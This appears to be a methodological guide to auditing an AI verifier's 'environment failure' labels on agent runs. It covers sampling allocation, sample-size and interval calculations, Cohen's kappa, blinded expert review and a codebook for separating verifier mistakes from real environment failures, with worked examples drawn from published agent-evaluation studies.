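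A simpler rule would be to take every case in the stratum that is too small and fill the rest of the sample at random from the others. If only 20 uncertain cases existed, the auditors would read all 20 and add 8 random cases with the other labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* merged strata to handle a similar shortage. One judge gave its lowest score on only about two tasks, so the researchers combined that score with the next one up. They also state that their results describe the validation sample, not average agreement over the whole benchmark.

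MemGuard also reports a second, much larger check, which compared 51,896 of the verifier's decisions about task completion with the benchmarks' own outcomes. The verifier's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) was 88.1%. This check covers far more cases than people could read, but it tests only judgments of task completion, which the benchmarks already score. It can't show whether the evidence in a trajectory supported the agent's answer or whether the lesson would apply elsewhere.

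### Dividing the sample between flagged and unflagged runs

If the team cared only about the overall share of environment failures, the standard method, *Neyman allocation*, would be more efficient than a 50/50 split. It makes each stratum's sample proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation within it, which minimises the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed number of cases (*TS-Neyman*, 2026).

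The standard deviation of a yes-or-no judgement with a true rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as more of the cases have the same answer, so a stratum in which nearly all of them do needs fewer readings for its size.

Suppose the team expects 60% of the flagged runs and 8% of the unflagged runs to be environment failures:

- Flagged: 200 × √(0.60 × 0.40) = 200 × 0.490 ≈ 98
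- Unflagged: 800 × √(0.08 × 0.92) = 800 × 0.271 ≈ 217

The flagged stratum's share is 98/(98 + 217), or 31%, so the team would read 31 flagged and 69 unflagged runs. The table compares this with three other ways of drawing 100 runs. Each figure is an approximate 95% margin of error in percentage points, adjusted for the finite size of the strata.

| Design | Flagged runs read | Unflagged runs read | Overall share of environment failures | Precision | Share of unflagged runs missed |
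|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20 | about 80 | ±7.2 | about ±20 | about ±6 |
| Proportional to size | 20 | 80 | ±6.1 | ±20 | ±6 |
| Neyman | 31 | 69 | ±5.8 | ±16 | ±6 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | ±6.3 | ±12 | ±7 |

Compared with Neyman allocation, equal allocation adds only half a percentage point of uncertainty to the estimate of the overall share and gives a much better estimate of precision. The team wants both figures, so 50 and 50 is a sensible choice. It would be less sensible if the unflagged group were 50 times as large as the flagged one.

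Neyman allocation also depends on rates that the team doesn't yet know. If the team trusted the verifier too much and assumed that only 1% of the unflagged runs were environment failures, the formula would give 55 flagged and 45 unflagged runs, which is too few unflagged runs.

Liu, Zou and colleagues found this problem in real evaluation data (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026). They grouped model answers by an automatic judge's score and compared ways of choosing which answers people should label. Unequal allocation sometimes reduced the error considerably, but increased it when the judge gave confident scores to answers on which human judgements varied. Learning the allocation from a small pilot was also unreliable. A cautious version of this method helped for 17 of 19 systems in one dataset, but in only one of eight comparisons using human preferences. They recommend starting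 with proportional allocation within groups of similar scores.

The possible savings from Neyman allocation are fairly modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), the mean squared error was about 91% of that of simple random sampling under either equal or proportional allocation, and about 84% under an approximation of Neyman allocation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that unequal allocation saved at most 12.9% of human reviews, in a case where the model predicted human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in the other. A team that uses Neyman allocation should set a minimum number of cases for each stratum, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does, so that a wrong guess can't leave a stratum almost empty.

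### How many cases are enough?

The answer depends on what the team wants to estimate. For a share *p* from a random sample of *n* independent cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *n*, with *d* as the desired margin, gives

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If the team expects a precision of about 60% and wants a margin of 10 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.24/0.01, or about 92 flagged runs. Because only 200 flagged runs exist, the requirement falls to 92/(1 + 91/200), or about 64. The planned 50 would leave a margin of about 12 points.

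A different calculation applies when auditors hope to find nothing. A benchmark developer might want to show that broken tools affect fewer than 5% of runs. Mohl and colleagues worked out how many transcripts someone must read without finding a violation before ruling out a given rate. The derivation is short:

1. A random case has the error with probability *r*, and the reviewer notices it with probability *s*. The chance that a case produces a confirmed error is therefore *rs*.
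2. The chance that *n* independent cases produce no confirmed errors is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, this chance should be no more than 0.05. Solving for *n* gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *rs*).

With a rate of 5% and a reviewer who notices 80% of errors, the formula gives 74 cases. If the reviewer notices only half, it gives 119. Mohl and colleagues round these to about 75 for human reviewers and 120 for automated scanners.

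| Rate to rule out | Reviewer notices every error | Reviewer notices 80% | Reviewer notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

For a limit of 2.5%, Mohl and colleagues give 199 cases at 50% sensitivity and 99 for a perfect reviewer, but those figures fit a limit of 3%. Anyone planning for 2.5% should use the larger numbers in the table. The formula also assumes that people check every suspected error, so no false alarms remain. It further assumes the cases are independent, so 74 attempts at the same few tasks would not be enough.

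The *rule of three* is a simpler version for mental arithmetic. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x* when *x* is small.

Suppose the experts find no environment failures among the 50 unflagged runs they check. The rule gives an upper limit of 6%, or 48 of the 800 unflagged runs, and a more exact calculation lowers it to about 45. If 120 of the 200 flags were real, the verifier's apparent recall would be 100%, but its true recall could be as low as 73% (120 of 165).

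Estimating recall takes the largest sample, because only true errors count towards it. Mohl and colleagues suggest aiming for about 100 confirmed positives. With 100 drawn at random, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for a recall of 85% and about 10 points for a recall of 50%. If the error occurs in 10% of cases, finding 100 positives means reading about 1,000 cases.

Reading more flagged cases collects confirmed errors faster, although Mohl and colleagues still ended up with only 10 to 62 per type of error. But the extra confirmed errors don't make the recall estimate much more precise, because most of its uncertainty comes from the unflagged cases. In the running example, finding 4 environment failures in the 50 unflagged runs would give a recall of 65%. Chance alone could easily change that count to 2, which would give 79%, or to 6, which would give 56%. A team that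 mainly wants to know recall should therefore spend any extra time on unflagged runs.

### Perfect scores in small samples

Small audits often report perfect agreement, such as 10 out of 10. The usual margin-of-error formula fails in this case because it depends on *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the observed agreement rate *p* is 1. The formula then gives a margin of zero, even though ten cases can't prove that the verifier never errs.

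An *exact interval*, or Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by including every true rate that could reasonably have produced the result. If the verifier's true rate of correct labels is *L*, the chance of *n* correct labels in a row is *L*ⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the value at which *L*ⁿ = 0.025, or *L* = 0.025^(1/*n*). The lower limit is 69% for 10 correct labels out of 10 and 59% for 7 out of 7. It would rise to 83% with 20 out of 20 and to 93% with 50 out of 50.

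Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the *Wilson interval*, an approximation that also works for small samples. Its lower limit is 72% for 10 out of 10 and 65% for 7 out of 7. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested several methods on simulated yes-or-no results. With 15 cases, Wilson intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, contained it only 69% of the time. Choosing between exact and Wilson intervals matters much less than avoiding methods that fail on small samples.

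Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, built an automated analyser that sorts failed web-agent runs into four types. They checked it on 40 human-labelled examples, ten for each type.

| Failure type | Agreement with people | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Got stuck midway | 10/10 | 69% to 100% |
| Stopped at the wrong page | 10/10 | 69% to 100% |
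| Made no reasonable attempt | 8/10 | 44% to 97% |
| Other | 9/10 | 55% to nearly 100% |

The intervals overlap too much for the audit to show whether the analyser is worse at recognising one type than another. Agreement across all 40 cases was 92.5%, with an interval of 80% to 98%, but the sample had equal numbers of each type, whereas "got stuck midway" made up roughly 42% to 49% of the baseline models' failures in the actual results.

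What the 10/10 result means also depends on how the researchers chose the ten examples of each type. If they used the human labels, as the description suggests, 10/10 estimates recall, because the analyser recognised all ten runs that people considered stuck. It doesn't show what share of the analyser's own "stuck" labels are correct. The researchers call the exercise a sanity check, and it is reasonable evidence that the analyser usually works. It is weaker evidence for the exact share of failures in which an agent got stuck, which they use to motivate the design of their new agent.

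Before recalculating the MedCalc benchmark's answers, Ye and colleagues had an automated auditor examine all 1,047 test cases, and it flagged 279 as likely errors. One physician reviewed seven of the flagged cases and agreed with the auditor on all of them. If the seven were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the auditor's precision would be 59% to 100%, or about 165 to 279 correct flags.

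But the physician was one of the researchers, chose the seven cases from within his own specialty, and read the auditor's criticism of each answer before judging it. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the effects of these choices. Because all seven cases were flagged, the check gives no information about wrong answers the auditor passed. The researchers used the result to decide that a larger recalculation was worth doing, and seven cases were probably enough for that.

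## Running the expert review

The team now has a frozen codebook and a sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Two experts will decide which of these 100 runs were environment failures. The audit will treat their decisions as correct, so any mistake they make will distort the verifier's measured accuracy. Suppose the verifier and the experts are each correct on 95% of runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of runs, and the verifier will appear to be 90.5% accurate instead of 95%. If they tend to misread the same runs, the audit could overstate the verifier's accuracy.

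### The procedure in order

1. Choose reviewers with the expertise that the label requires.
2. Train them on practice cases from outside the sample.
3. Give them the full evidence for every case.
4. Hide the verifier's label and reasons.
5. Collect each reviewer's judgements separately.
6. Measure agreement before the reviewers discuss anything.
7. Resolve the disagreements, and keep the original answers.

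Reviewers of "environment failure" labels need to know how websites and browser tools fail, and what a competent agent could have done instead. The people who built the verifier should not be reviewers, because they probably share the assumptions behind it. Rosset and colleagues had their own staff label 140 runs under the guidelines that had shaped the verifier, and the kappa between the verifier and those labels was 0.64. The kappa was 0.39 with outside annotators' initial judgements on a different set of 106 runs. Shared assumptions may explain only part of this gap, because the two sets contained different tasks and the researchers had also used the 140 runs to develop the verifier.

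The outside annotators first practised on ten runs with known answers. The team in the running example can use its pilot runs for this, since they come from an earlier test. A reviewer who still doesn't follow the codebook on clear practice cases needs more training before reviewing the sample.

Experts need the full evidence, not just a summary. This means the task, the scoring rule and the whole trajectory, including screenshots and error messages. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, although the abstract on the agent's screen gave 2.8%. A reviewer could catch this only by opening the right screenshot. The team should allow enough time for this kind of reading. At 15 minutes per run, 100 runs take each expert 25 hours.

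Someone outside the review should hide the verifier's label by removing its verdict, reasons and highlighted passages, then shuffling the flagged and unflagged runs together. A checklist written by the verifier is a less obvious problem, because if it leaves out a requirement, the reviewers and the verifier could both overlook it. Rosset and colleagues' annotators worked from the verifier's list of success criteria, though without its scores.

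Each expert should submit every judgement before seeing the other's. Having both experts read all 100 runs doubles the work, so a team with less time could have both read a random 40 and divide the other 60 between them. The agreement figure would then be less precise, and there would be no second expert to catch mistakes in the 60.

The experts can then reopen the runs they disagree on, and each can point to the step that supports their answer. If they still disagree, a third expert, who also hasn't seen the verifier's label, decides or marks the run "undecidable". If both experts misread a run in the same way, this procedure won't catch the mistake and the wrong answer becomes the reference label, so it is worth having the third expert also read a few of the runs they agreed on.

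### A blinded audit of 200 scientific outputs

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in a small audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. In their setup, an agent writes a program meant to behave like an existing piece of scientific software. A verifier then checks whether the two programs' outputs are equivalent, using a set of comparison rules rather than a language model.

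The researchers froze the verifier's rules and then made new test cases from 100 tasks, although they had drawn on the full set of tasks when tuning the verifier. For each task they took one correct output and one they had deliberately spoiled, for example by changing a unit or distorting a shape. Two annotators separately judged whether each of the 200 outputs was equivalent to the original software's output. The annotators saw neither the intended answer nor the verifier's decision.

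The annotators agreed on 192 cases (96%). After they resolved the other eight, the verifier matched the final judgement in 196 cases (98%), with an exact 95% interval of 95% to 99.5%. It accepted two of the 100 invalid outputs and rejected two of the 100 valid ones. Most of these disagreements involved numbers close to the permitted tolerance, or 3D shapes with the same surface but a different mesh.

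The review also checked the researchers' own intended labels, which matched the final human judgement in 196 of the 200 cases. Even labels set by construction can therefore be wrong. The annotators agreed with each other on 14 of the 16 cases that the researchers had picked as especially difficult.

The 98% figure applies to a set in which half the outputs were valid. In the main test, the agent's first attempt passed on only 22.8% of tasks. If about 23% of real outputs were valid, and the verifier accepted 2% of invalid outputs and rejected 2% of valid ones, about 6% of the outputs it accepted would be invalid. The verifier's error rates could also be higher on real outputs, because agents may make subtler mistakes than the ones the researchers introduced.

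### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance.

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) includes a table that allows a full calculation. The study covered agents that answer questions from stored records of past conversations. A language model judged whether each answer was correct, and people independently labelled 200 of those answers.

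| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: correct** | 129 | 9 | 138 |
| **Model: incorrect** | 7 | 55 | 62 |
| **Total** | 136 | 64 | 200 |

1. The model and the people agreed on 129 + 55 = 184 answers, so *p* is 0.92.
2. The model called 69% of the answers correct and the people called 68% correct. By chance, both would say "correct" 0.69 × 0.68 = 46.9% of the time and "incorrect" 0.31 × 0.32 = 9.9% of the time, so *e* is about 0.568.
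3. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568), or about 0.81.

The paper gives 0.82, but the difference is too small to matter, and the sampling error is larger. An approximate standard error for kappa is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (1 − *e*), which is 0.044 here, so the 95% margin is about ±0.09.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the label is. In each row below, two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases.

| Cases flagged by each rater | Cases flagged by both | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
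|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 20 | 15 | 68% | 0.69 |
| 50 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |

The two raters in the top row agree on 90% of cases only because both leave most cases unflagged. They never flagged the same case, so a kappa near zero is a fair measure of their agreement.

But kappa also depends on how common the error is, so a low value doesn't always mean poor reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of true errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, and they make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be about 0.72 if half the cases had the error, but about 0.41 if only 5% did. This makes it risky to compare kappas from audits with different mixes of cases, or to apply fixed verbal grades such as "substantial" to them.

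A second table from Yuan and colleagues, closer to the task of labelling causes, compares how the model and people sorted 200 wrong answers into three types. In a *retrieval failure*, the agent never received the stored information it needed. In a *utilisation failure*, it had the information but used it badly. In a *hallucination*, it contradicted its own stored records. The model and people agreed on 176 answers (88%) according to the table, although the paper's text gives 85%. People labelled 77% of the answers retrieval failures, so chance agreement is high and kappa works out at only about 0.65. Of the 39 answers that people labelled utilisation failures, the model labelled 16 as retrieval failures. The model was therefore much better at recognising a wrong answer than at identifying which part of the system had failed.

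In the running example, kappa will be least reliable for the 50 unflagged runs, where environment failures are rare. If each expert finds four failures and three of them are in the same runs, kappa is 0.73, but it drops to 0.46 if only two are. The team should publish the full table of the experts' judgements for each group, so that readers can see how few cases kappa is based on.

### Judging again with the verifier's reasons in view

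Reviewers who can't see the verifier's reasons may miss something mentioned in them. Rosset and colleagues measured the effect of showing people the reasons later. They used 106 runs of Fara-7B on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, and at least two annotators judged each run in two stages.

In the blind stage, the annotators decided whether the agent had achieved the user's goal (the outcome) and whether it had worked well (the process). In the informed stage, they saw the verifier's verdict, scores and reasons, and said whether they agreed. The researchers took a majority vote for the outcome, with a third judgement to break ties.

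After seeing the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, or 16.6%. They changed 31 from success to failure and two to success, agreeing with the verifier each time. Only one annotator changed a judgement to disagree with the verifier. The verifier's kappa with the human labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and raw agreement from 79% to 91%.

The change also affects the agent's estimated success rate. The published error rates imply that people passed about 30 of the 106 runs in the blind stage and about 17 in the informed stage. That rate is therefore about 28% or about 16%, depending on which human labels one trusts.

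One reading is that the verifier supplied useful evidence, and an annotator's written comments support this with checkable details. The annotator had given too much credit to work that looked methodical. In a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, the agent applied the right filters but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. In another task, it found the names of the maps the user wanted but left them out of its answer.

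The other possible explanation is *anchoring*, a tendency to move towards an answer that someone has already suggested. The annotators were shown a verdict and had to agree or disagree with it, and a fluent explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Hu and colleagues' work on security flaws gives a reason for caution here, because it found faulty reasoning about as often behind right verdicts as behind wrong ones.

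The changes were mostly towards the verifier, which is only weak evidence of anchoring. An annotator who already agreed with the verifier had no reason to switch after reading an argument for the same verdict, so almost every change would be towards the verifier whether its reasons were good or merely persuasive.

Many of the changes were probably real corrections, given how specific the annotator's examples are. But even if all 34 changes were correct, the informed labels would still favour the verifier. Reading its reasons leads people to reconsider runs where they disagree with it, but does much less to expose mistakes they share with it. Agreement therefore rises while the shared mistakes stay in the reference labels.

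A team can test for anchoring by giving reviewers a few practice runs with a deliberately wrong verdict and a plausible explanation. If reviewers often accept these verdicts, their agreement with the verifier is weak evidence that the verifier is right. The audit's main figures should come from the blind judgements. The experts can then read the verifier's reasons and propose changes, citing the step in the trajectory that supports each one. A third expert who doesn't know which answer came from the verifier can decide whether to accept each change.

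#### Why the headline kappa is 0.58

In their main results, Rosset and colleagues give a kappa of 0.58 for these runs, which matches neither 0.39 nor 0.63. According to an appendix, this figure uses the informed labels and averages three runs of the verifier. The 0.63 apparently comes from a single run. The researchers compare 0.58 with the agreement between two annotators and conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

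| | Blind stage | Informed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and human label, raw agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Verifier and human label, kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 (average of three runs: 0.58) |
| Two annotators, raw agreement | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Two annotators, kappa | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The conclusion holds for the informed labels. In the blind stage, raw agreement was also about the same, but the verifier's kappa was well below the two annotators'. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people had passed. Because it passed so few runs, much of its agreement with people was on failures, which both would often report by chance. With about 100 runs, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 for each kappa, so part of the gap could be due to chance. Still, the blind figures support the claim less strongly than the headline result does.

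The two annotators' kappa fell in the informed stage even though they agreed more often, again because of prevalence. They labelled fewer runs as successes, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%. This increase more than offset the gain in raw agreement.

### When experts dispute the answer key

Careful reviewers sometimes disagree because the reference answer itself is doubtful. A public example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with published research. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent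 of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post, reproduces parts of FutureHouse's analysis.

The disputed questions have different faults. One answer says that an opened single-dose ampule of medicine must be used within one hour. FutureHouse's reviewers, supported by an independent expert, read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, and it may not be a gas. A third answer says that adult snakeflies feed on nectar. FutureHouse found no record of this, but that doesn't prove the answer wrong, because a record might still exist.

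In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. They used several reviewers and gave the question's author a chance to reply. When they counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to, a rule closer to FutureHouse's, the figure rose to 25%. They estimate a rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark.

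The rule for combining reviewers therefore accounts for seven of the eleven percentage points between 18% and 29%. The remaining four could come from chance or from the different selection of questions. Either rule can bias the measured error rate. Suppose three reviewers, working independently, each notice a real error 60% of the time and wrongly object to a sound answer 5% of the time. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, they will catch 94% of the errors but reject 14% of the sound answers. If two must object, they will reject less than 1% of the sound answers but catch only 65% of the errors.

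The original review had looser rules than either check. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Question writers also had to show that leading AI models got their question wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key can easily pass that test. Suppose 5% of submitted questions had a wrong key, and models correctly answered 80% of the sound questions but never matched a wrong key. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and 5 with wrong keys would pass, so about 21% of the accepted questions would have a wrong key.

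An audit of a verifier can have the same selection effect. If the experts and the verifier are both usually right, the few cases where they disagree will include a large share of the experts' mistakes. Someone should re-read those cases before they are used as examples of verifier error.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later re-examined the whole benchmark, confirming 668 questions without changes, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Two teams of experts independently proposed each repair, and other experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

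On the questions where the researchers had changed the problem or the answer, AI models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher than before. Errors in the answer key had evidently caused many correct answers to be marked wrong. Some of the gain might instead have come from the experts consulting AI models' solutions, which could have moved a few answers in the key towards those that models tend to give.

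For each uncertain question, Zhai and colleagues recorded the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might settle it. The team with 1,000 failed runs can do the same for its undecidable cases and report a range. Suppose the experts confirm 30 of the 50 flagged runs as environment failures, reject 16 and can't decide on 4. Precision in the sample is then between 60% (if none of the 4 was an environment failure) and 68% (if all of them were). Dropping the 4 runs would give 65%, but this assumes that they resemble the other runs, which may well be false.

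### Eight rejected successes in AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for testing automated judges, contains 1,302 web-agent runs labelled by human experts. Its annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-read 30 runs that these annotators had labelled successful, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the agent had to search a page for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

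The result shows that a careful second reading can overturn many expert labels, but the re-reading was not blind, since all 30 runs carried the same label. The expert also applied Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines for success, so some of the eight overturned labels may reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes by the original annotators. The sample is small, and the exact 95% interval for the share of labels overturned is 12% to 46%.

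The 8/30, or 27%, that Rosset and colleagues call a false positive rate is actually one minus the precision of the success labels. A false positive rate divides by the number of truly failed runs, which can't be determined from these 30 runs because the expert read none with a failure label.

The size of the difference depends on which runs one includes. Of the 595 runs that ended within their step limit, the original annotators labelled 312 successful and 283 failed. If 27% of the success labels (about 83) were wrong and every failure label was correct, the false positive rate would be 83/(83 + 283), or 23%. The other 707 runs exceeded the limit, and the annotators labelled 663 of them failures. If all the labels on these runs were correct, including them would add no mistakes but would lower the rate to 83/(83 + 946), or 8%.

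## Telling a verifier's mistake from a real environment failure

The label "environment failure" is correct only if something went wrong, the agent couldn't have avoided it, the task's designers didn't intend it, and it changed the result. Experts can check these conditions one at a time after they have recorded their blind judgements and seen the verifier's reason.

### Four questions for one case

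1. **Did the reported event occur?** If nothing in the raw record corresponds to it, the label is a *verifier hallucination*. If something did happen but the verifier took it for something else, the label is a *verifier misreading*.
2. **Was the event outside the agent's control?** If the agent caused it, or could have got round it with the tools and time it had, the failure is an *agent error*.
3. **Was it unintended?** If the designers put the obstacle there on purpose, it is an *intended difficulty*.
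4. **Did it decide the outcome?** If the agent got past the obstacle, or would have failed without it, the obstacle is an *incidental fault*.

A case is a true environment failure if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the expert can't answer a question from the record, the case is *undecidable*, unless the answer to another question is clearly no. If the verifier invented or misread an event, the expert still has to find out why the run failed, and can ask the last three questions about what actually happened.

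Answering the first question requires the raw record of requests, replies and screenshots, because a summary may repeat the mistake under review. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which an agent had to find a particular train's arrival time. A language model blamed the failure on the agent's inability to find a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. Screenshots matter too. When Dong and colleagues removed them from their 150 runs, one of their two model judges changed its verdict on 12 runs and the other on 13.

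Rosset and colleagues sort agents' unsupported claims into three types that also apply to verifiers' claims. A *contradiction* conflicts with the evidence, as when an agent reports that a site has no booking system but a screenshot shows its booking calendar. A *fabrication* has no basis. An *omission* comes from looking at too little evidence. For example, an agent might name the top hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. A verifier makes an omission when it reads one error message and reports that a site was down throughout the run.

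τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents, has good examples of intended difficulty. Some of its tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. A verifier that blames the booking system for blocking the change has reported a real obstacle but misunderstood its purpose. Such tasks need careful scoring too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

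### One mistyped address

Suppose a tester asks an agent for a library's Sunday opening hours. The agent reports that it couldn't find them, and the verifier labels the run "environment failure" on the grounds that the library's site was down. The log shows that the site was up, since it answered the agent's only request with a 404 "not found" error. The agent had caused the error by typing "opening-huors" at the end of the address.

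A 404 reply means the server responded but had no page at that address. An outage would usually produce no reply, or a code such as 503, "service unavailable". The verifier therefore misread a real event, and the run failed because of an agent error. *AgentAtlas* (2026), which adopts the nine failure categories of Barke and colleagues, has a category for this kind of mistake, where the agent uses the right tool with the wrong path or target.

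Now suppose that the agent typed the address correctly, that every request received a 503 reply until time ran out, and that the hours weren't available anywhere else. The answer to all four questions is yes, so this is a true environment failure. Changing one fact at a time gives a different classification:

| Changed fact | Question affected | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The page loaded at once, and the agent overlooked the hours | The outage did not occur | Verifier hallucination; the run failed through agent error |
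| The agent had sent hundreds of requests in a minute, so the server blocked it | The agent caused the problem | Agent error |
| The testers had switched the server off to see whether the agent would admit that it had no answer | The obstacle was deliberate | Intended difficulty |
| The page loaded on the third request, and the agent read out the Saturday hours | The outage did not decide the outcome | Incidental fault; the run failed through agent error |
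| The log contains only "page failed to load", with no address or code | Nobody can tell what happened | Undecidable |

If the tester's instructions had contained the misspelt address, the fault would be outside the agent's control, but the codebook would class it as a task defect.

Recording these classifications helps the team improve the verifier. Suppose the experts reject 20 of the 50 flagged runs and find 2 hallucinations, 6 misreadings, 7 agent errors, 1 intended difficulty and 4 incidental faults. The verifier was wrong about what happened only in the 8 hallucinations and misreadings. In the other 12 runs, it reported a real event but drew the wrong conclusion, so giving it a clearer definition of "environment failure" would help more than making it quote the log.

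### Causes the agent can and can't control

The second question is usually the hardest. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built, called the Universal Verifier, works from two lists of causes:

| Outside the agent's control | Within the agent's control |
|---|---|
| Platform problems, such as a CAPTCHA or a login page when the agent has no password | Choosing the wrong product, place, person or service |
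| Something that no longer exists, such as a discontinued product or a closed business | Faulty reasoning about the task |
| Something unavailable, such as a sold-out item or a fully booked date | Claiming success without evidence, or inventing information |
| A search with no results that meet all the conditions | Giving up after a single failed attempt |
| | Skipping required steps or ignoring available filters |

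The left-hand column is broader than the team's definition of "environment failure". A sold-out item is outside the agent's control, but nothing in the environment is broken, and "sold out" may be the correct answer. In one of Rosset and colleagues' tasks, the agent must report the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or state that no such flight exists. The verifier counts the points for the price only if there is such a flight. A team that used the left-hand column as its definition would count some ordinary facts as environment failures.

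In their list of error types, Rosset and colleagues put "environment failure" under "execution and strategy", together with arithmetic mistakes and skipped steps. The total for that heading therefore can't be used as a count of agent errors.

Reviewers also have to avoid judging the agent by what they know from reading the whole run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a decision as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. If two sites list the library's hours and nothing suggests that the first is out of date, choosing it isn't an error, but it would be if the page were headed "Hours for 2019".

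### Separating process from outcome

The Universal Verifier scores process and outcome separately, so an agent that worked well isn't penalised for an obstacle. Suppose a user asks an agent to put a certain product in a shopping cart. The agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login that the user hasn't supplied. If the agent reports the problem clearly, it gets full marks for process, although the outcome is a failure. A single score would either penalise the agent for the login page or wrongly mark the task as done.

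According to Rosset and colleagues' table of typical situations, an agent that finds another route and delivers the right result passes on both process and outcome. But the two scores often differ. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, GPT-5 passed 63.5% of runs on process and 39.9% on outcome. A run passes on process with 80% of the available points, so an agent can lose some points for its own mistake, deliver a wrong answer because of it, and still pass on process. The gap of nearly 24 points therefore shouldn't all be attributed to the environment.

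People also find process harder to judge than outcome. In the blind stage, Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators agreed with each other on process in 72.8% of runs (kappa 0.45) and on outcome in 79.6%. Agreement on process was still 72.8% after they saw the verifier's reasons. An audit of "environment failure" labels depends on the same kind of judgement, since reviewers have to decide whether the agent did enough.

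### Giving up, running out of time and missing tools

A verifier's mistake can be hard to tell from a real environment failure when an agent stops after one blocked attempt. Rosset and colleagues list giving up after a single failed attempt as the agent's fault, but their table of situations gives full process marks to an agent that reports an obstacle clearly and tries no alternative. An agent that meets a CAPTCHA, reports it and stops fits both descriptions. The first rule makes sense when a retry might work, as with a page that failed to load, and the second when retrying won't help, as with a login page. Reviewers won't always know which kind of obstacle the agent met.

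The simplest solution is to specify the number of further attempts in the codebook. The team could require two more, at least 30 seconds apart, plus a search for another source if the task allows one. Any number is somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed one at least makes reviewers' answers comparable.

Another option is to have the test software retry. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, the software retries brief connection errors a limited number of times. If infrastructure problems still prevent a run from finishing, it receives no score. Invalid tool calls, wrong decisions, and running out of budget through the agent's own fault count as failures. In one set of experiments, 11 of 2,073 planned runs went unscored. Analyses limited to scored runs exclude these cases, while a paired comparison counts them as failures. The choice hardly matters with so few, but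 it could matter a great deal if an unreliable site affected a tenth of the runs.

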